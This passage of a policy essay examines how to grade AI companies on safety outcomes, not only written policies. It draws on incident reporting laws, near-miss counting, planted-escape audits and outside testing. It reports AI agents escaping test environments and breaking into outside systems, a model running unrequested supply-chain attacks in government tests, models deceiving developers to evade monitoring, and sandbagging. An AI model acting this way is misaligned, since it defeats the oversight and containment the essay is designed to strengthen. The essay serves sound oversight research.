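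Another problem is that hospitals can only report the harm they find. Karl Bilimoria and colleagues (2013) studied blood clots after surgery in *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure*, using records for nearly a million Medicare patients at 2,786 American hospitals. Clots often cause no obvious symptoms, so the number recorded depends on how often doctors order scans. The researchers split the hospitals into four equal groups by how much they scanned.

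| | Hospitals that scanned least | Hospitals that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Clots recorded per 1,000 patients, adjusted for risk | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The hospitals that scanned most did about five times as many scans as those that scanned least, and recorded nearly three times as many clots. Hospitals with better marks for their facilities and accreditation gave slightly more of their patients preventive treatment, yet they recorded more clots than hospitals with poor marks (6.4 per 1,000 compared with 4.8). A patient who chose a hospital by its clot rate could easily have picked a worse one. The study can't fully rule out that some hospitals scanned more because their patients had more clots, but better detection is the likelier explanation, because the clot rates were adjusted for risk and rose steadily across all four groups.

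This finding applies to AI companies more directly than the others do. Developers find problems by reading the logs of agent tests, much as hospitals find them by scanning patients. Bilimoria and colleagues could get the number of scans at each hospital from Medicare, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how many logs those companies read.

### Where grades did go with less harm

Restaurant hygiene grades, the usual example of successful grading, probably led restaurants to clean up for inspectors, but it is no longer safe to conclude that they reduced illness. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest health inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure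 through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the evidence and found that it didn't support crediting the grades with the drop in illness. A very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades came in, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Other counties in the region that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent effect.

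Crash-test ratings have stronger support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, rates cars by crashing them. In its original side test, a 3,300-pound barrier hit the driver's side at 31 miles an hour, and instruments in the dummies measured the forces on the body. Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund (2011) compared the ratings with driver deaths in real side crashes over ten years, adjusting for factors such as vehicle weight. Drivers hit on their own side were 70% less likely to die in a car rated "good" than in one rated "poor". The reduction was 64% for "acceptable" and 49% for "marginal", so the risk of death was lower at each step up in the rating.

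Companies can build for the test even with these ratings. In 2016 the institute took seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned a "good" rating when the front corner on the driver's side struck a barrier, and repeated the test on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough for the same rating. Some manufacturers had strengthened the side the institute tested. The institute could discover this because it had the cars and could test the other side, and it soon added a passenger-side rating.

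Three differences seem to explain why crash-test ratings worked when so many other grades didn't. The testers examined the car itself, not the manufacturer's description of it. Crashes are so common that researchers could check the ratings against thousands of deaths. And the test closely resembles a real crash, so a car that protects a dummy in the test will probably protect a driver on the road.

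| Grade or measure | Outsiders examined the thing itself | Harm common enough to check | Measure close to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care membership | No | Yes | No |
| ESG scores | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Nimrod safety case | No | No | Partly |
| BP's injury rates | No | Only for everyday injuries | No |
| Bypass death rates | Partly, through hospital records | Yes | Yes |
| Crash-test ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
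| AI safety scorecards | Only through benchmarks | No | Mostly no |

Bypass surgery death rates measured harm directly, but they still fell short as grades because surgeons could change which patients were counted, whereas a car maker can't choose which of its customers will have an accident.

AI graders could examine more for themselves and use measures closer to the harm, but catastrophes would still be too rare to check their grades against. Nuclear power is the nearest precedent for an industry with that problem. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and its teams evaluate plants in person. King and Lenox contrast it with Responsible Care and cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessment of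 a plant to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Rees's evidence is weaker than the crash data because it is a detailed case study with no comparison group.

King and Lenox attribute the difference to the small number of companies, regulation that reduced competition between them, and a regulator that could punish anyone who cheated. King later drew a similar lesson from other industries, that effective programmes rely on outside pressure and clear, impartial checks of compliance (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). The leading AI companies are also few, but they compete hard. The penalty under SB 53 is a fine, whereas the nuclear regulator could close a plant.

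## Proposals to score outcomes and incidents

California officials may soon be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI model, a power like the nuclear regulator's. The state government recommended this in November 2026, along with independent tests from training through deployment and a longer list of incidents that companies must report, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to approve these changes. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly.

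Tests, audits and incident reports could let graders score what happens at a company as well as its written policies. Companies can cheat on each of these in different ways, and the law keeps much of the new evidence secret.

### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm or near-harm from AI. The Partnership on AI launched it in 2020, and the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit a case, and editors decide what to include. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and group news stories. It separates incidents, in which an AI system leads to harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) lists 29 details for an incident report, seven of them mandatory, so that countries can compare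 their records.

A grader could count each company's entries in an incident database with almost no effort. But the count would partly measure press coverage, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will attract more coverage than a small one. Journalists also can't report a break-in that only the developer knows about. A company could lower its count by settling complaints quietly.

An incident shows that at least one of the four links from text to risk failed, but not which one. The company may never have promised a safeguard, it may have ignored its promise, or the safeguard may not have worked. A grader can learn more from the company's response, such as how long a fix took and whether the same thing happened again. The Future of Life Institute's new incident indicator also covers the response, but the reviewers include the indicator in a single grade for the whole domain.

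### Incidents that companies must report

Governments can demand what journalists can't see. The table compares three sets of reporting rules.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, to companies that signed |
| What companies report | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | A similar list | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches |
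| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | A yearly summary | No public register |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. Under this definition, a company wouldn't have to report the theft of a copy of its most dangerous model if nobody had yet been hurt. It also wouldn't have to report an agent that escaped its control without injuring anyone.

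The fourth kind comes closest to a near miss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The developer makes that judgement first, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. The EU code probably comes closer to covering events like the Hugging Face break-in, because its list includes serious cybersecurity breaches.

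The reporting deadlines depend on what a company knows. SB 53's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that never reads its logs has nothing to report. New York's deadline starts earlier, when the company learns facts that make it reasonable to believe an incident occurred, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). This makes it harder for a company to delay a report by calling its investigation unfinished, but gives it no more reason to look for incidents.

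Graders won't be able to use most of these reports. California exempts them from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) adds that even legislators may get versions without details that companies call trade secrets. New York's reports are also exempt from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the register entry in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because officials will combine and anonymise the cases, the summary could show that the industry had, say, 30 incidents without showing whether one company had 28 of them.

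Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential AI safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already have. A regulator with reports from several states could publish a yearly count of each company's reports, which would be enough for a scorecard, without releasing the technical details.

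California's recommendations would also shorten the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours and cover more kinds of incident, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In September, Governor Newsom had asked for ways to include loss-of-control incidents such as the recent hackings, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). If legislators agree, the state will start to collect reports of the events that bear most directly on catastrophic risk.

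### What a record without catastrophes can show

Counting catastrophes alone would be useless for grading. Nine companies over three years make 27 company-years, and none of the nine has caused a catastrophe of the kind the frameworks address. If each company had a constant yearly rate r, and the companies were independent, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−27r). That chance falls to 5% when r is ln(20)/27, or about 0.11. A rate of 11% a year for every company is therefore just about compatible with the clean record at 95% confidence. (Treating each year as a yes-or-no trial gives 10.5%.)

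At that rate the nine companies together would cause about one catastrophe a year, so the record rules out very little. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 company-years without a catastrophe, or 33 years for nine companies. Even this is optimistic, because the calculation assumes a constant rate. Models become more capable every year, so three years without a catastrophe are poor evidence about the fourth.

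Comparing companies is harder still. Suppose that highly graded companies have a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and the others 2%, a difference that any regulator would care about. The usual formula for the number of company-years needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ at 0.01 and p₂ at 0.02, n is 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300. With four companies in each group, the comparison would take nearly 580 years, during which the first group would cause about 23 catastrophes and the second about 46.

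### Near misses

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they are easier to count. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, so that the better companies have one a year and the others two. The same calculation then needs about 24 company-years in each group, or six years with four companies in each. The comparison works only if near misses turn into catastrophes equally often in both groups. A company that has many small escapes but is excellent at stopping them would look worse than it is.

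The near misses also have to be the kind that can lead to a catastrophe. BP's injury rate at Texas City was falling, but it was based on events that were easy to count and had little to do with explosions. An AI agent leaving its test environment is a step toward loss of control, while a chatbot giving bad medical advice mostly isn't.

Nuclear regulators have a more careful method. Since 1979, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission programme has estimated how likely each equipment failure or operating error at a plant was to end in damage to the reactor core, given the safety systems that were still working. An event counts as a precursor if the probability was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through most of the steel in one part of the reactor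 vessel's lid. No accident followed, but the regulator classed it as a significant precursor.

Adding up each event's probability of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of risk. Suppose a company had two events in a year that each had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and ten that each had a one-in-100,000 chance. Its estimated risk for the year would be 0.002 + 0.0001, or about 0.2%. The first two events account for nearly all of that, so hiding one of them would lower the estimate far more than hiding all ten of the others.

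Nobody can yet properly estimate how likely an AI incident was to lead to catastrophe. Engineers can list the ways a reactor core might overheat, but researchers disagree about how an escaped agent would cause mass harm. A company would also argue for low probabilities in its own cases. A cruder scale could rank incidents by how many barriers were left when they ended. An attempt that the test environment blocked would rank lowest, followed by an agent that got out but stayed on its developer's systems, one that reached another organisation, and one that kept running after staff tried to stop it. Outsiders could place most of the 2026 cases on this scale using the companies' own accounts.

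### Counting exposure and rewarding honest reports

Any incident score needs a denominator. Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 test runs come to 4.3 per 100,000. If the six were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 1.6 to 9.3, but they share a cause, so the true uncertainty is larger. A rival that reported three break-ins in 20,000 runs would have half as many incidents but a higher rate, 15 per 100,000.

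Runs are easy to count but easy to inflate, since a company could split one long test into a hundred short ones. Hours of agent activity would be harder to inflate, especially if graders counted only agents with tools that could reach a network and grouped them by the model's capability. Graders should publish both the incident rate and the total number of incidents, because the rate indicates how well the company runs each test and the total shows how often it puts other people at risk. One of California's recommendations would help by requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, much of which outsiders can't see today.

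The score also has to correct for how hard companies look for escapes. An auditor with access could plant fake escapes in a company's logs and see how many its staff notice. In the earlier invented example, company A noticed eight escapes and company B noticed four. If A caught 80% of the planted escapes and B caught 10%, the auditor would estimate 10 real escapes at A and 40 at B, which were the true figures. The planted escapes would have to resemble real ones, and the company would have to be unable to recognise them as fake. Hospitals could similarly adjust their blood clot rates for how many scans they do.

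Scoring incidents can give companies a reason to hide them. If a scorecard deducts 5 points for every incident that becomes known, a company that reports an incident always loses 5 points, while one that hides it loses them only if someone finds out. If the scorecard instead deducts 1 point for an incident that the company reports on time and 10 for one that it is caught hiding, reporting loses fewer points on average whenever the chance of discovery is above 10%.

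American aviation has a rule of this kind. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally waive the penalty, though not for accidents or crimes. A scorecard would need similar limits. A company shouldn't get the lower deduction twice for the same cause, or it could keep reporting the same failure without fixing it.

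### Testing models and safeguards directly

Outside testers can measure how a model behaves before an incident occurs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before and after release with the companies' cooperation. In September 2026 it reported on simulated tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's filters for cyber requests switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software other people rely on. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the model's task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

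By the formula above, about 40 runs of each model are enough to distinguish rates that far apart. The main advantage of testing over counting catastrophes, or even near misses, is that testers can run as many attempts as their budget allows.

The Astra result shows how the model behaves without one of its safeguards, which is the part of exposure that neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute scores. It doesn't show how often the released product would behave this way, because customers get the model with the filters on. Testers attack a safeguard to find out whether it works. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed about forty times as long to get around the second one's protections against biological misuse. Testers still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried.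 A grader could score the hours needed, which would be much better evidence about the third link than a clause promising "robust safeguards".

Companies could game such tests by tuning their filters to known attacks or by submitting a more cautious version than the one they sell. Graders could reduce both problems by testing the product as ordinary customers get it, without warning, and by changing the attacks each time. Stelling and colleagues note that an advanced system might also hide dangerous abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

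That wouldn't cover models a company uses only internally. New York launched a state testing centre in November 2026, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that it can study only what companies disclose publicly. The centre couldn't study a prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

### Paired indicators, risk estimates and safety cases

Tests are more useful if somebody has decided beforehand how to respond to the results. Siméon Campos and colleagues propose a way to do this in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), on which SaferAI based its criteria. A Key Risk Indicator is a measurable signal that stands in for risk, such as a model's score on hacking tasks. A Key Control Indicator is a measurable target for how well a safeguard works. Under the framework, a company pairs the two, so that when the risk signal reaches a threshold,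 the safeguard must meet its target. If it can't, the company stops development or deployment until it can.

The thresholds should follow from the amount of risk the company accepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an escape does damage only if the model is skilled enough to break into another system and the company fails to stop it in time, and that these are independent. If the company accepts a 3% chance of damage from each escape, the pairs follow:

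| Risk indicator: share of break-in tasks the model completes | Control indicator: share of planted escapes the company stops in time | Remaining chance of damage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% |
| 30% | 90% | 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% |
| 60% | 95% | 0.60 × 0.05 = 3% |

As the model improves from 30% to 60%, the company has to halve the share of escapes it misses. Stelling and colleagues would add a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

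SaferAI now gives credit for writing down such pairs. A grader with the measured values could score whether the company meets what it wrote down. That would test whether the safeguard works and, through the risk model, whether it removes enough risk. Few companies are ready for this, since all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept. A company could also choose an easy test for its control indicator, or raise the risk threshold just before its model reaches it.

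Graders could score each company's own estimates of risk. They could ask each company for the probability that one of its agents will break into an outside system in the next six months, then compare the answer with what happened. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a break-in occurred, a company that had forecast 1% would score 0.98, and one that had forecast 40% would score 0.36. Exaggerating the risk would be penalized if no break-in occurred, because the 40% forecast would then score 0.16 and the 1% forecast almost 0. Each company would need dozens of forecasts before its score meant much, and even then the score would measure how well the company understands its risks, not how large they are.

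A safety case puts the whole argument that a system is safe into one document. According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for frontier AI usually claim either that the model can't do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it is unlikely to try. The first claim gets harder to make with each generation of models, so companies will depend more on the other two, which have weaker evidence.

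A grader who gives credit for having a safety case would repeat the mistake behind the Nimrod safety case. A better method would give independent reviewers time to attack the argument, then score how many of their serious objections the company answers with new evidence. This would test, at least on paper, whether the safeguard works and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The method depends on reviewers seeing the full text, and companies would be tempted to show them an edited version.

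### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

None of this shows whether a company follows its own rules from day to day. Only someone with access to its records could check that. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they approach outside assessment and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as taking a "light-touch approach that focuses on transparency".

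Illinois will introduce independent compliance audits at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a New York proposal for state-licensed independent auditors. If auditors check companies only against their own frameworks, those with vague frameworks will pass easily, and the penalties under SB 53 have a similar weakness. California's recommendations partly avoid this problem because the state would set the baseline standards.

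Auditors who depend on AI companies for work may also go easy on them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. California's experts recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings. A public grader might still see only a summary.

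The companies have offered something similar. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for rivals. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see unreleased models, watch whether staff read the logs, and notice when a warning doesn't reach the leadership, as happened before the Hugging Face break-in. Of all the proposals, this would test the second link best.

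For now it is a pledge, so a scorecard that gave points for it would be grading text again. The points should depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators, which systems they can see, whether they can publish without permission, and whether the company can end the arrangement. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate only one week of its incident, which shows how much the scope of an investigation can matter.

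As with catastrophes, an audit that finds no failures needs a large sample to show that failures are rare. If an auditor checks 50 randomly chosen test runs and finds that staff reviewed every log, up to 6% of all logs could still be unreviewed, at 95% confidence. With 300 runs and the same result, the limit falls to 1%.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 a year after it passed, Singer and colleagues (2026) see the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. They conclude that California will need to strengthen outside assessment and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Without both, the state would trust companies much more than it verified what they do.

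### The case for grading text anyway

The demand to grade outcomes also comes from people who want less regulation. When Newsom signed SB 53, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that companies would have to prepare for hypothetical risks instead of "addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Regulators who took that literally would act on the worst risks only after people had died.

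Stelling and colleagues explain why learning from accidents, as older industries do, may not work for AI. Some harms, such as an AI-enabled biological weapon, could be irreversible or global, so there might be no chance to learn from the first one. AI abilities may also improve faster than safeguards, models might get around their controls, and competition pushes companies to hurry. A grader can read a company's framework before any of this happens, with little effort, and outsiders can use the text as a baseline to notice if the company weakens its promises.

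This is a good argument against waiting for catastrophes, but a much weaker one for relying on documents, because independent testers and auditors can also work before any harm occurs. They need more money and access than people who read documents, and companies can refuse them. Documents are probably the best evidence available about companies that refuse, and about dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

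### One indicator scored four ways

A scorecard could use all four kinds of evidence and show them separately. For example, one indicator, worth 100 points, could be whether a company keeps its agents contained during tests. The point values, the two companies and their results in this example are invented.

| Evidence | How the grader scores it | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: is the promise written down? | Up to 10 points for a firm promise to block unauthorised internet access, review logs within a day and name someone who can stop a test | Firm and complete: 10 | Vague: 4 |
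| Verified practice: does the company keep it? | 25 points × the share of 300 randomly chosen runs in which an auditor finds that staff followed the rules | 40%: 10 | 80%: 20 |
| Test result: does the safeguard work? | 40 points × the share of 100 planted escapes that the company blocks or catches within an hour | 30%: 12 | 80%: 32 |
| Incident record: do agents still get out? | 25 points, less 1 for each escape per 100,000 runs and 10 for each one the company hid | 5 escapes per 100,000 runs, one hidden: 10 | Won't disclose its number of runs: 0 to 25 |
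| Total | | 42 | 56 to 81 |

Company X found 1.5 escapes per 100,000 runs, but it catches 30% of planted escapes, so the grader divides 1.5 by 0.3 and estimates 5 per 100,000. The grader gives Company Y a range for its incident record because Y has not disclosed enough to show whether the record is good or bad. Ranking companies by the lower end of their range would still give Y a reason to publish its number of runs.

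If only written policy were scored, X would beat Y by 10 points to 4. With all four kinds of evidence, Y scores higher, even if its incident record earns no points. Another grader might reasonably choose different weights, and readers could apply their own because the scorecard shows the score for each part. The scorecard should also list the number of runs and the capability of the models next to the total, since a company with 81 points could still cause more escapes than a lower-scoring company if it runs a hundred times as many agents.

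A few indicators can't be scored in all four ways. For instance, nobody can ethically test a company's response to a real release of a biological weapon, though testers could run a drill. Shutdown is easier to test. California's experts want developers to show that they can shut down a model in an emergency, and an inspector could time how long it takes to stop every copy.

Graders could fill in the text row for every company now. The other three rows depend on companies giving auditors and testers access, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. If California adopts its recommendations, regulators will have much of the evidence for those rows, but the public will be able to compare companies only if the state also publishes the results with company names.
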